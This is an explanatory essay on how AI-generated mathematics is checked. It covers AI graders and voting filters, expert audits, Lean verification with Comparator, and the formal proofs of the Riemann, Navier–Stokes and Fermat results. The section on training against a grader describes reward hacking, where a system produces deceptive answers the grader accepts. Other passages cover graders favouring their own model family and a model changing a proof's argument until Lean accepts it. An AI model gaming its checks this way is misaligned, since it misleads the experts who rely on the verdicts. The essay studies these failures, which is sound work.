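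Lean can check more of mathematics than problem-specific programs can, but it has gaps. A conjecture can be stated in Lean only if the definitions it needs are in Lean's mathematical library or can be added briefly. A proof may also depend on standard theorems that the library lacks, and the AI system then has to prove them within its budget. OpenFrontiers includes a wider catalogue of 12,151 problem records, of which 93% are from mathematics and only 16% have a Lean statement. Somebody could probably write one for many of the others. The limit is firmer outside mathematics, because neither a Lean proof nor a short program can establish what a drug does in patients.

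Some valuable work also earns no credit on these tests. A mathematician who shows that one conjecture would imply a famous unsolved one has explained why the first is so hard, but hasn't proved or disproved it. None of the tests measures the ability to ask a good question either. Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof, considers that a larger part of his research than solving problems.

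These omissions matter less when the aim is to compare models. Every model is given the same problems under the same rules, so a faulty statement is likely to help or hurt them about equally. Organisers can test a new model on the day of its release without recruiting referees. First Proof's problems and marking changed between batches, but a fixed set of Lean statements keeps results comparable over time, provided the organisers remove problems once their solutions become public.

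What a comparison of models can show depends on how hard the problems are. FrontierMath Erdős could not rank the four models that scored zero against each other, although each success is a result mathematicians care about. *OEIS Open* can separate many more models, but mostly on conjectures few people had tried to prove.

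## Can AI models do the checking?

Many candidate answers are prose arguments that neither a short program nor Lean can grade as written. An AI grader can read them immediately and cheaply. Organisers can use it as a filter to decide which answers experts read, or as a judge whose verdict is final. If experts read everything that passes, a false positive wastes some of their time, but if nobody does, the problem is wrongly counted as solved.

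### How an AI grader works without an answer key

The simplest AI grader works from a single set of written instructions. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) includes a prompt in which the model must act as "a strict grader who pretends not to know much math". The model works through the whole proof, quoting a few sentences at a time and checking them for unjustified claims or misapplied theorems. It must not fill gaps, because a grader that supplies a missing step may credit the proof's author with it.

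A model's verdict can change from one run to the next, so organisers often run the grader several times and combine the verdicts. Suppose a grader passes 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and its runs are independent. Requiring all three of three runs to pass an answer lets through 73% of the right answers and 2.7% of the wrong ones. Requiring only a majority lets through 97% of the right answers and 22% of the wrong ones.

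The votes can also come from different models. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, had three inexpensive models grade 1,000 olympiad proofs, with a correct proof and a marking scheme to consult. Human graders had also passed 85.5% of the proofs that all three models passed. A majority vote, which is less strict, passed 91.2% of the proofs that the human graders had passed.

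*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds checks for particular faults. In one, the model guesses the question from the answer alone, then compares its guess with the real question. This can expose an answer that addresses a different question. In another, the model checks the answer's facts, arithmetic and logic.

In a long proof, a grader can lose track of what earlier steps established. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) has a model rewrite the proof as short blocks, each with its own assumptions, conclusion and argument, and check each block separately. In one olympiad solution, an early step showed that a set cannot contain both d and −d. A later step treated this as meaning that all the nonzero members had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second, and the error is easier to see when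 the two statements are next to each other.

Experts can also write a rubric for the AI grader to apply. For each research task in *FrontierScience*, a specialist divided 10 points among specific requirements, such as deriving a particular equation. GPT-5 awards the points, and an answer with at least seven counts as a success. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 itself tied for the highest success rate, at 25%. *FrontierScience* reports that the AI grader's judgments "did not meaningfully differ" from human ones when both used the rubric, but it lists its dependence on the grading model as a limitation. Rubrics like these are hard to write for an open problem, because the specialist would need to know which intermediate results a correct answer contains.

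### What a filter saves

In Google DeepMind's run on the Erdős problems, 13 of the 200 gradable candidates (6.5%) were correct and answered the intended question. The table shows how two hypothetical filters would perform on 1,000 candidates with the same share of such answers.

| Filter | Good answers kept | Bad answers kept | Share of kept answers that are good | Expert checks per good answer |
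|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65 | 935 | 6.5% | 15 |
| Keeps 80% of good and 10% of bad | 52 | 94 | 36% | 3 |
| Keeps 80% of good and 50% of bad | 52 | 468 | 10% | 10 |

A filter that keeps 10% of the bad answers saves about four-fifths of the expert time spent on each good answer, while one that keeps 50% saves only about a third. Rejecting bad answers matters more than keeping good ones because bad answers are so numerous here. Even if the weaker filter kept every good answer, only 12% of the answers it kept would be good.

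The stronger filter would still be a poor judge, because almost two-thirds of the answers it passes are wrong. It would do worse on harder problems, where fewer candidate answers are correct.

### UQ's unanswered questions

The 500 questions in UQ come from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites. Nie, Liu and colleagues began with about 3 million unanswered questions on 80 sites. Automatic rules reduced these to 33,916 by keeping only questions that were at least two years old, had no answers at all and had enough views and votes for their site.

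GPT-4o then attempted these questions, and a second model, o4-mini, assessed the questions and the attempts. A question passed if o4-mini rated it clear, solvable in principle and objective, and estimated at most a 40% chance that GPT-4o's answer was right and at most a 70% chance that an expert could solve it. This left 7,685 questions, from which human reviewers chose the final 500. The site classes 395 of them as science, which includes mathematics. Some of the questions may have stayed unanswered because few qualified people noticed them.

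The standard filter uses OpenAI's o3 model in three stages. It first checks whether the answer fits the question, then checks the facts and logic, and finally checks whether the whole answer is correct. At each stage, the model gives a verdict and reconsiders it twice, and a single rejection ends the process.

Having experts grade every verdict would have been expensive, so Nie, Liu and colleagues measured the filters on about 500 answers to questions from *Humanity's Last Exam*, which has an answer key that the graders did not see. About 13% of these answers were right. The published accuracy figures imply the following rates.

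| Grader | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Share of passed answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one simple prompt | 91% | 89% | 13% |
| o3, one simple prompt | 78% | 45% | 21% |
| o3, standard three-stage filter | 34% | 11% | 31% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both filters must agree | 25% | 6% | 40% |

With the simple prompt, Claude passed nearly every answer, so it was useless as a filter. The strictest combination removed most of the wrong answers but also three-quarters of the right ones. Its verdicts were correct 85.4% of the time, while a grader that rejected every answer would have been correct 87% of the time. Adding stages did not reliably help either. With five stages instead of three, o3 passed fewer right answers, and a smaller share of the answers it passed were right.

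These figures may somewhat understate how well the filters perform, because experts dispute many of the official answers in *Humanity's Last Exam*. When an official answer is wrong, a filter that accepts the right one is scored as making an error.

On the 500 unanswered questions, OpenAI's o3-pro had the most answers pass the filter, at 75 (15%). Across eight models, 144 questions received at least one answer that passed. By 22 September 2025, experts or the original askers had checked answers to 91 of these questions and found correct ones for only 10. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent works, which the filter had not detected. The true share of right answers may be higher than 10 in 91, because reviewers can usually refute a wrong answer faster than confirm a right one.

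The eight models produced 4,000 answers, and 193 passed the filter. If it had let through 11% of the wrong answers, as it did on *Humanity's Last Exam*, more than 400 would have passed. The filter was evidently stricter on the unanswered questions, but most of the answers that passed were still wrong because right answers were so rare. Error rates measured on exam questions are therefore at best a rough guide to how a grader will perform on open ones.

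UQ relies on volunteers to review the answers on its website. UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* now lists nine models but only 10 solved questions, the same number as in September 2025. GPT-5 has had 88 answers pass the filter, more than any other model, but none is listed as a verified solution. The site last posted news in August 2025. The filter could be run on new models without volunteers, but confirming their answers depends on people who have had little reason to return to the site.

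### AI graders against human experts

First Proof's referee reports record what experts found wrong with each solution, so they can serve as a test for AI graders. From the June batch, Barkallah and colleagues selected 16 solutions on which the referees agreed, 13 flawed and three correct. The referees had found 24 errors in these solutions. When asked directly to look for mistakes, GPT-5.5 found 54% of these errors, and about a quarter of its objections matched nothing in the reports. Checking each proof in blocks raised the share of errors found to 66% without adding false alarms.

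A grader that misses 46% of the errors can pass fewer than 46% of the flawed proofs, because it only has to find one serious error to reject a proof. But the test was probably easier than refereeing a whole batch, because it left out the solutions the referees disagreed on. It also left out all the work of one system whose proofs contained many errors.

The results were worse on human-written papers. Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 mathematics papers with 109 errors that their authors later acknowledged. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, read each paper eight times and still missed about 40% of the errors, with or without blocks. It also objected to several other passages per paper. Some of these objections may have been right, since authors do not find or announce all their mistakes.

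*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) points out that a wrong claim in the middle of a proof can be hard to spot because every later step may follow correctly from it. Training a grader specifically for the task has not solved this problem. In *ProofVerifier* (2026), training raised accuracy on proofs written in the style of research articles only from 65.0% to 67.5%.

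Experts do not always agree with each other either. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems, and two experts then marked the solutions from 0 to 7. The experts gave the same mark to 58% of the 48 solutions and were within one point of each other on 85%. Their agreement was 0.76 on a scale that counts large differences more heavily, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. None of the 20 AI models in the study agreed with the experts that closely.

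AI graders can also be too strict. *LemmaBench* (2026), which had mathematicians review 44 AI-written proofs of research-level statements, found that AI graders tended to reject proofs for imprecisions that people would ignore. If graders with this fault are used to filter answers, they discard good ones, and no one notices unless experts read some of the rejected answers.

Marks depend on the grader. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) compared AI and human marks on 90 proofs, each marked out of 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro's marks were 0.34 points higher on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro's, even though both used the same rubrics. The human marks were closer to the newer model's. If an organiser changes graders between two tests, part of any apparent progress may come from that change.

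An AI grader and human experts can give similar average scores while disagreeing about individual answers. On graduate-level graph theory in *GTBench* (2026), an AI grader gave GPT-5 82% and human experts gave it 81%. But across the models tested, the AI grader's agreement with individual experts was mostly only moderate. On one topic, the experts attributed most failures to invented claims, while the AI grader attributed the same failures to the choice of algorithm. *GTBench* suggests that the grader has trouble with subtle errors of definition in long proofs.

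Outside mathematics, graders often judge whether a proposal sounds workable. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues (2025) asked 20 AI researchers to compare AI-generated solutions to research problems with the published ones, without saying which was which. They thought the AI's proposal solved the problem better in 73.5% of the comparisons where they had a preference. The team then used GPT-OSS-120B, which had also written many of the proposals, to judge solutions to problems from 1,214 papers, and the success rate was above 70%. Both the researchers and the model judged written plans, which can be persuasive and still fail when someone runs the experiment.

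### When the grader and the solver make the same mistakes

Language models are trained on much of the same text, so a grader may accept the same false theorem as the model that wrote the proof. Suppose 45% of wrong answers contain an error the grader cannot recognise, and it passes 10% of the other wrong answers. It passes about 50% of wrong answers overall, like the weaker filter in the earlier table. Requiring an answer to pass three runs hardly helps, since the 45% get through each time. Each additional run also gives the grader another chance to reject a right answer.

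In the First Proof test, repeating GPT-5.5's direct check found almost no additional errors, while repeating the check in blocks raised the share of errors found from 66% to 71%. At least two of the three systems whose solutions remained in the test ran mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which is closely related to GPT-5.5. This shared origin may explain why GPT-5.5 missed some errors, but Barkallah and colleagues did not test whether an unrelated model would have caught them.

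Google DeepMind's run had a similar problem, in that all 137 of its fundamentally flawed candidates had already passed Aletheia's built-in verifier. The verifier had missed their errors once, so running it again would probably have removed few of them.

Nie, Liu and colleagues found direct signs of favouritism. With simple prompts, OpenAI's models overrated the answers of other OpenAI models, Gemini overrated its own answers, and Claude overrated the answers of every model. The three-stage filter removed most of this bias, but several models still ranked first under one grader and multiple places lower under another.

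Combining unrelated models should help if their mistakes differ. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, a mixture of Nemotron and two Gemini models matched human marks better than repeated runs of Nemotron alone. But UQ's tests show that adding weak graders to a majority vote can dilute the judgment of a strong one. Voting also can't correct an error that all the models share.

### Training a system to satisfy its grader

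Developers can also use an AI grader during training, rewarding a system whenever the grader accepts its answer. This reinforces right answers, but also any wrong answers the grader fails to catch.

Suppose the earlier filter keeps 80% of good answers and 10% of bad ones, and training makes the system produce only the kinds of answer that used to pass, in the same proportions. The share of good answers rises from 6.5% to 36%. But the filter now accepts everything, so the apparent success rate is 100% and experts no longer learn anything from its approval. If deceptive answers are easier to produce than right ones, further training could lower the share of good answers again.

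Something similar can happen without training, when a system revises its work until a grader approves. Barkallah and colleagues describe a failure that other researchers call a "Cognitive Well", in which the grader misses the same basic mistake across a family of attempted proofs. To deal with this, those researchers extracted individual claims and had the grader check each one in a fresh context, without the surrounding argument.

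Mishra and colleagues tried to limit the problem by having an outside critic accept or reject each proposal without scoring it, since a numerical score would give the system more to exploit. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), a grader developed alongside the system it graded, and a later revision restored its agreement with human marks. Under the revised instructions, the grader gave credit to valid proofs that differed from the reference solution and failed proofs with fatal gaps. This correction was possible only because people had marked some of the proofs.

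Using the same grader for training and testing makes the problem harder to detect. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains models to find errors in proofs and uses the same grading prompt for the training reward and the final score. The grader compares each model's findings with experts' notes, which limits how far the model can stray from the experts' judgments. But a second grader not used in training would give better evidence that the model had improved.

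### Experts as auditors

AI graders can also help experts by pointing out where their judgments may be wrong. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited researchers with doctoral-level expertise to check claims in AI-written reports on their own specialities. The team hid test claims among the others. About four-fifths of these test claims were genuine sentences that the team had altered to introduce an error. Working from scratch, the experts judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly.

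In the next round, an AI agent checked the same claims and gave its evidence wherever it disagreed with the recorded verdict. The experts then compared the two arguments and changed the verdict if the agent's argument was stronger. Their accuracy rose to 80.4%, and two more rounds with better agents brought it to 85.3% and then 90.9%.

The experts did more than defer to the agent. The published breakdown matches the first audit, in which the agent alone was right on about 73% of the test claims and the experts ended at about 80%. When an expert was right at the start and the agent was wrong, the expert kept the right verdict about five times out of six. But on 11% of the claims both were wrong at the start, and the experts corrected none of these. An audit triggered by disagreement gives experts no reason to recheck mistakes they share with the agent.

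It also made good use of expert time. On the 621 claims in the main test set, the first round took 65.5% of the experts' hours. The three audits together took 34.5%, because fewer claims needed attention each time (361, then 247, then 182). Each claim also took less time, about half as long in the first audit and less than a third as long afterwards. Some of the improvement may have come from looking at familiar claims again. In a simulation that audited only a random three-quarters of the disagreements, final accuracy was still 89.5%.

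*ProofLoom* (2026) uses a similar arrangement to grade Lean code. An expert and an AI model each rate the work independently, and a second expert steps in only if the two ratings differ. This saves most of the second expert's time, but an expert still has to rate every piece of work.

The AI agent in DeepFact eventually reached 87.2% accuracy on its own when it ran on GPT-5. That figure may overstate its ability, because earlier versions of the same agent had raised many of the objections that shaped the final verdicts. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates can adapt the verdicts to an agent's tendencies, and they plan a fresh expert audit whenever more than 5% of the verdicts have changed. The claims also concern what published research already supports, and an agent that searches the literature has much less evidence to use when the answer is new.

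### When would an AI grader be good enough?

There are good reasons to expect models to get better at checking quickly. The models in UQ's accuracy tests date from 2025 or earlier, and more capable models generally graded better. Barkallah and colleagues found that checking proofs in blocks helped every size of GPT-5.4 they tried, so gains from better methods can add to gains from better models.

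Graders will also become more useful if the systems they grade make fewer mistakes. When 90% of candidates are right, a filter that keeps 80% of the good answers and 10% of the bad ones leaves a set that is almost 99% right. Even the weaker filter, which keeps half of the bad answers, reaches 94%. ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch, so a 90% success rate is realistic for some kinds of question. It is far from realistic for FrontierMath Erdős, where GPT-6 Astra solved 3% in the main test.

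An AI grader does not have to be perfect to replace a referee, since referees make mistakes too, but experts have to show that it is reliable on the kind of problem at hand. If they check 60 answers that the grader has accepted and find them all correct, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of its acceptances are wrong. At 12 hours per answer, as in First Proof, this would take 720 expert hours. Showing that fewer than 1% are wrong would take 300 answers and 3,600 hours. Only three of the 16 solutions in the First Proof test were correct, far too few for either purpose.

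Researchers have found cheaper substitutes for new refereeing, including planted errors, papers whose authors corrected them, and problems with known solutions. But a grader could do well on these and still miss the mistakes that a new AI system makes on an open problem. Some developers acknowledge the limits of their checks. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* used a language model to compare its system's results on First Proof's third batch with the published answers, and states that these grades are not proof reviews.

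The measurement also goes out of date when the solver or the grader changes. A new solver may make errors that the grader has never encountered, and a new version of the grader may miss different errors, as the two Gemini models' marks suggest. Experts would then have to check another random sample of the accepted answers, and also of the rejected ones if losing good answers matters.

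## Does a machine-checked proof replace the expert?

Johannes Kepler proposed in 1611 that nobody can pack equal spheres more densely than grocers do when they stack oranges in a pyramid. Thomas Hales's proof combined hundreds of pages of argument with extensive computer calculations. According to The Indian Express, referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent years on the proof but could not certify it as a whole, so Hales looked for a way to have a computer check it. Writing the proof in a formal language took about 20 work-years and about 500,000 lines.

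The journal had found qualified referees and given them plenty of time, but the proof was too large for people to check. A proof assistant can easily check large proofs, but writing the formal proof took a lot of work, which AI systems can now do. In 2026 Claude wrote Lean proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, each more than 25 times as long as the formal proof of Kepler's conjecture.

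### How Lean certifies a proof

Lean checks a proof by checking a program. A mathematical statement becomes a type, which specifies exactly what a program must return, and a proof is a program that returns it. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the program receives two numbers, a and b, along with whole numbers i and j for which a = 2i and b = 2j. It must return a whole number whose double is a + b, with a justification. It returns i + j, justified by the rule that 2i + 2j = 2(i + j). Lean's kernel confirms that each piece has the required type. Because a and b stand for any even numbers, one check covers every case.

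Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean* that users have to trust only the kernel, which is small. Everything else, including any AI system that writes proofs, searches for a proof the kernel will accept. A model can therefore find a proof by guessing, because the kernel rejects wrong guesses.

Every proof also starts from axioms, and Lean can list those on which a theorem depends. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three:

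- Two statements that imply each other count as equal.
- A proof may pick a member from any collection that is not empty.
- Objects that mathematicians choose to identify, such as the fractions 1/2 and 2/4, count as equal.

If an author leaves a step unfinished or adds an assumption, another entry appears in the list.

The kernel is a program and could contain a bug, so programmers have written several independent versions. Slides from Lean (2026) list kernels in C++, Rust and Lean itself. As Hindustan Times points out, a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another, so agreement between them is much stronger evidence than one kernel's result.

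### Four conditions, one of which needs a person

Passing a kernel's check does not show that someone has solved a famous problem. A 12 November 2026 post on Xena, mathematician Kevin Buzzard's blog, set out four conditions that the Lean community has since used.

| Condition | What could otherwise go wrong | What can check it |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement is correct | The theorem has a famous name but a different meaning | People who know both the field and Lean |
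| The code compiles | Files are missing or contain errors | A large enough computer |
| The code proves that statement | The author has redefined a term, so the theorem only looks like the famous one | A comparison program |
| The proof is valid | A step is missing, or the proof exploits a bug | The kernel and independent checkers |

Names and symbols in Lean can mislead. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write a complicated statement and name it "TheRiemannHypothesis". An author can also redefine the natural numbers and then prove something that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem.

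A program called Comparator guards against such tricks. Like the programs that grade Lean-based tests, it checks the statement and the axioms and runs the proof through Lean's kernel. Someone writes the intended statement in a separate file. According to Lean's reference manual, Comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, an isolated environment where malicious code can do no harm. It exports the proof as plain data, runs the kernel on the export and checks that the theorem matches the one in the separate file. It also rejects any axiom that the user has not permitted. According to Reservoir, Lean's index of software packages, these guarantees depend on the sandbox working and the kernel being correct. If users add a second kernel, only one of the two has to be correct.

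None of this shows that the statement in the separate file means what mathematicians intend. The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, ζ(s), which takes a complex number s. The values of s where ζ(s) = 0 determine how far the count of prime numbers strays from the usual estimate. Mathlib, the Lean community's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis roughly like this: for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

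The statement requires that s is not 1 because every function in Lean has to return a value for every input, so Mathlib gives ζ(1) a placeholder value. A number theorist might wonder about this condition, since ζ has no value at 1. Seeing that it is harmless requires knowing both the mathematics and Lean's conventions. The expert also has to check the definition of ζ and the definitions it depends on. A missing condition, like the one Erdős left out of problem 75, is even harder to catch.

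*Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) gives an example of what happens without expert checks. In spring 2026 Meta announced that its AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. Meta reported formalizing 56% of the target statements in one of the books. Jack McCarthy, a member of the Lean community, looked through them and concluded that none was accurate. Lean had accepted the code, and Meta had relied mainly on other AI systems to judge whether the translations were faithful.

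Checking the statement of a machine-checked theorem takes a person the same time whether the proof has 100 lines or 17 million. For very long proofs, this saves a huge amount of time compared with refereeing. It saves less when an AI system proves hundreds of obscure theorems, as in OpenAI's October release, because a person has to check each theorem's statement.

### The Riemann hypothesis in a day

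Alpöge announced his proof in a four-page note on his website, with the Lean code but no readable version. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he replaced it with a series of transformations, and that Claude worked out how many were needed. He admits that he is not yet an expert in Claude's parts of the argument and that his summary of them "might make zero sense".

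Referees could have done very little with this proof if it had been a conventional manuscript. The newspaper expected even the Lean code to take weeks to check, but the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day.

They could work so quickly because the slow human part was already done. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement of the Riemann hypothesis when it became part of Mathlib, and Alpöge's code depended directly on no other library. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes the remaining checks:

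- Dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. HuffPost Greece's *Μαθηματικός έλυσε με το ΑΙ την άλυτη από αιώνες υπόθεση Riemann* names the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland among those who confirmed that it compiled.
- Volunteers wrote a short file that contains the hypothesis and imports only Mathlib. Two independent programs, one of them Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly the same.
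- Lean's official kernel and several other checkers accepted the exported proof. Third parties had written some of these in different programming languages.

Two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they never accept a false proof if standard set theory is sound. This addresses the worry that an AI system might have exploited a flaw in Lean's logic. All the checkers worked on the exported data, so malicious instructions in the original files could not have interfered.

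The communities certified only the classical Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge says his method also proves the generalized version, which makes the same claim about a family of functions related to ζ. Many published theorems assume the generalized version, and anyone relying on those theorems would need to know that its formal statement is correct too.

On the same day, Alessandro Masullo released a conventional paper that also claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis. Datta (2026), in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*, reports that Masullo called it incomplete and that its logic has gaps. Specialists will have to judge whether anyone can fill those gaps, and there is no reason to expect an answer within a day.

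### What has happened to the Riemann proof since

People have begun to shorten the proof and make it more readable. Datta reports that one team compressed the 17 million lines to about 76,000 and found the result correct. If so, more than 99% of the original was unnecessary. At a minute a line, reading the short version would take one person about 1,270 hours, which a team could manage. Reading the original would take one person about 140 years of full-time work.

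A group in Zagreb led by Siniša Slijepčević has written what it believes is the first article to explain the proof step by step. srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a* reports that the group used its own AI platform, Aleph, and took only a few days. Slijepčević says the group also gave the proof a much clearer logical structure. But Lean has checked only the code, so someone still has to check that the article's explanation is right.

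Other readers are looking for new ideas in the proof. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, found many familiar ideas in OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. He says in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof by Alpöge and Claude looked completely different at first glance.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, has not decided whether to pay. Its president, Martin Bridson, says it wrote the rules before AI could do such work. He expects understanding the proof to take time, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and any award must wait until formal verification is finished. The same article reports that Alpöge has apologised for a joke about the written proof filling 250,000 pages, so that widely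 repeated number may not be a serious estimate.

### Lean code that does not follow the paper

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether their solutions can break down is another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI reported that they can, in a version of the problem where a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Unlike Alpöge, OpenAI published a written proof as well as Lean code.

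The 166-page paper has been hard to use. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)*, Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University complains that the paper doesn't distinguish the important parts from the routine ones. He and others nevertheless believed the result because the Lean code compiled.

Bastounis and colleagues object that the Lean code cannot vouch for the paper. They begin with a simple example, the claim that

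p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof, which factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this product is −1, while p(0) is 1, so the factorisation is false. They asked the model to write the argument in Lean. It used the correct factorisation instead, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the proof. The claim is true, and the Lean proof is right, but the proof that the model was supposed to translate is still wrong.

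The reason is that the model in such systems revises its Lean proof until Lean accepts it, using the written proof as a guide. The model gains nothing by staying close to the text, and if the text contains an error, the model must depart from the text to succeed.

Bastounis and colleagues found such departures in OpenAI's proof. One concerns a lemma about a function F that repeats in two directions, like a wallpaper pattern. N is an operation that takes the derivative of a function along one fixed direction, and N⁻¹ reverses it. The lemma limits how large N⁻¹F and its derivatives can be. Write ‖F‖ᵣ for the largest absolute value that F or any of its derivatives up to order r reaches. For any whole number m ≥ 0, the two versions are

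paper: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C × ‖F‖ₘ₊₄

Lean: ‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ K × ‖F‖ₘ₊₅

where C and K do not depend on F. The paper's version needs control of four additional derivatives of F, and the Lean version needs five, so Lean has verified a weaker bound.

The difference comes from the proofs. Both break F into waves, labelled by pairs of whole numbers k, and add up their contributions. Reversing N can magnify a wave by up to a multiple of 1 + |k|, but bounds on the derivatives of F compensate by limiting the size of the short waves. The contributions shrink like 1/|k|³ with four additional derivatives and like 1/|k|⁴ with five. In two dimensions the total is finite whenever the power is above 2, so the paper's stronger bound is very plausible, although Lean did not check it.

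The other example is a bound on a term involving pressure, which the paper uses to show that two solutions must be identical. The paper's bound depends on the size of the difference between the solutions, while the Lean version also depends on how steeply that difference varies. The paper proves its bound using a theorem from the literature, but the Lean proof needs only a more elementary fact. An AI system could have good reason to prefer the more elementary proof, since it would have to prove anything missing from Lean's library itself.

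### What the mismatch puts in doubt

The mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem. If the formal statement is correct, a valid Lean proof establishes the theorem whatever argument it uses, as Bastounis and colleagues accept. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong, but they argue that it needs the same refereeing as any other paper because the Lean code certifies a different argument.

This matters most to people who want to build on the work. A mathematician who uses the four-derivative lemma in another problem can rely only on the paper's short argument for it. Errors are also more likely to survive in a paper if readers assume a computer has checked it. OpenAI described its code as formalizing the "results" in its papers. That doesn't mean the code follows the papers' arguments, but a reader could easily miss the distinction.

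Finding these two mismatches took careful work by hand, even with GPT-6 Astra's help. Two examples cannot show how common the problem is in the remaining pages. Bastounis and colleagues expect to find more in OpenAI's separate proof about the Euler equations but have not examined it closely.

The code also doesn't establish whether the theorem answers the question the Clay Institute asked. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that this is for the institute and the field to judge, and OpenAI has said it will not claim the prize. In early December, mathematicians still had less confidence in this proof than in the Riemann proof, according to a BBC report relayed by Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*. It attributes some of their scepticism to claims that OpenAI relied on other researchers' work more than it disclosed.

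### Can a computer guarantee a faithful translation?

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their example is a textbook that lists equations, each with a number n and several unknowns. For one of these equations, the author defines N as the smallest n for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets r = 1/(N + 1), and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

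The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if N exists. Suppose the equation is x + y = n. Every n has the solution x = n, y = 0, so there is no smallest exception N, and r is undefined. A faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark, but Lean can be made to accept it. Lean's function for the smallest member of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty, so N becomes 0, r becomes 1, and the algebra holds.

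To avoid this mistake in every case, a translator would have to determine whether N exists for each equation in the list. Bastounis and colleagues use results on Hilbert's tenth problem to show that no program can do this if the list is general enough. It would be impossible even for someone who could solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program will ever stop.

This worst-case result has little bearing on ordinary papers. Mathematicians normally prove that an object exists before they use it, and a translator can translate that proof too. If the proof is missing, the translator can decline or state the existence of N as an assumption. Human experts would have no general method for the equations either, but they can still translate a textbook. Bastounis and colleagues leave open whether someone could build a system that translates only when it can be faithful.

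More practical help may come from tools that show where a formal proof and a text diverge. Coquand (2026), in *Unit*, presents a proof checker that reports which definitions it had to open at each step. If a written proof treats a step as obvious but the checker has to open dozens of definitions, the formal argument may differ from the written one. Coquand calls this evidence and not a guarantee, since two different arguments can open the same definitions.

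### Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines

The formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem shows what Lean can add to a proof mathematicians already believe. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, dozens of Claude agents wrote a complete Lean proof in 11 days, largely on their own. Anthropic announced the proof on 4 September 2026. The proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as Mathlib, and follows a simplified account of Wiles's argument from 1995.

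Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had been leading a project to formalize the same theorem, with a five-year grant of £1 million. In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he says the formalization "adds nothing" to the mathematics. He was already 99.9% sure Wiles's proof was correct. But he thinks AI systems may now be able to formalize much of the modern literature, which would expose errors and reduce referees' work.

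Formalizing a proof of this size is expensive. Anthropic used about six billion output tokens, the units in which AI companies measure and price text, to do it. The Next Web estimates their cost at $300,000, based on the price of a comparable public model. At $100 an hour, the same money would pay for 3,000 hours of expert time, or about 250 checks as long as First Proof's. Smaller proofs cost much less. Agents formalized Vinogradov's theorem on sums of three primes in three days using three personal Claude subscriptions.

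The agents stated and proved the 29,500 intermediate theorems that the final proof uses. According to Anthropic's technical report, people wrote no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Nobody had to vet the intermediate statements to trust the final theorem, because even if a theorem's name was misleading, the kernel would let later steps use only what the theorem actually stated.

People still review whatever goes into Mathlib, because the meaning of an intermediate theorem or definition matters when someone wants to reuse it. Buzzard, a Mathlib maintainer, says that the library does not accept AI reviews and that reviewers are reluctant to read AI-written code, most of which is poor. About 3,000 proposed changes are open, and more than 600 are in the review queue. None of Claude's 13 million lines can enter Mathlib under these conditions, so the formalization has saved referees'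 time but has not added the new material to the shared library.

### A false proof of the same theorem

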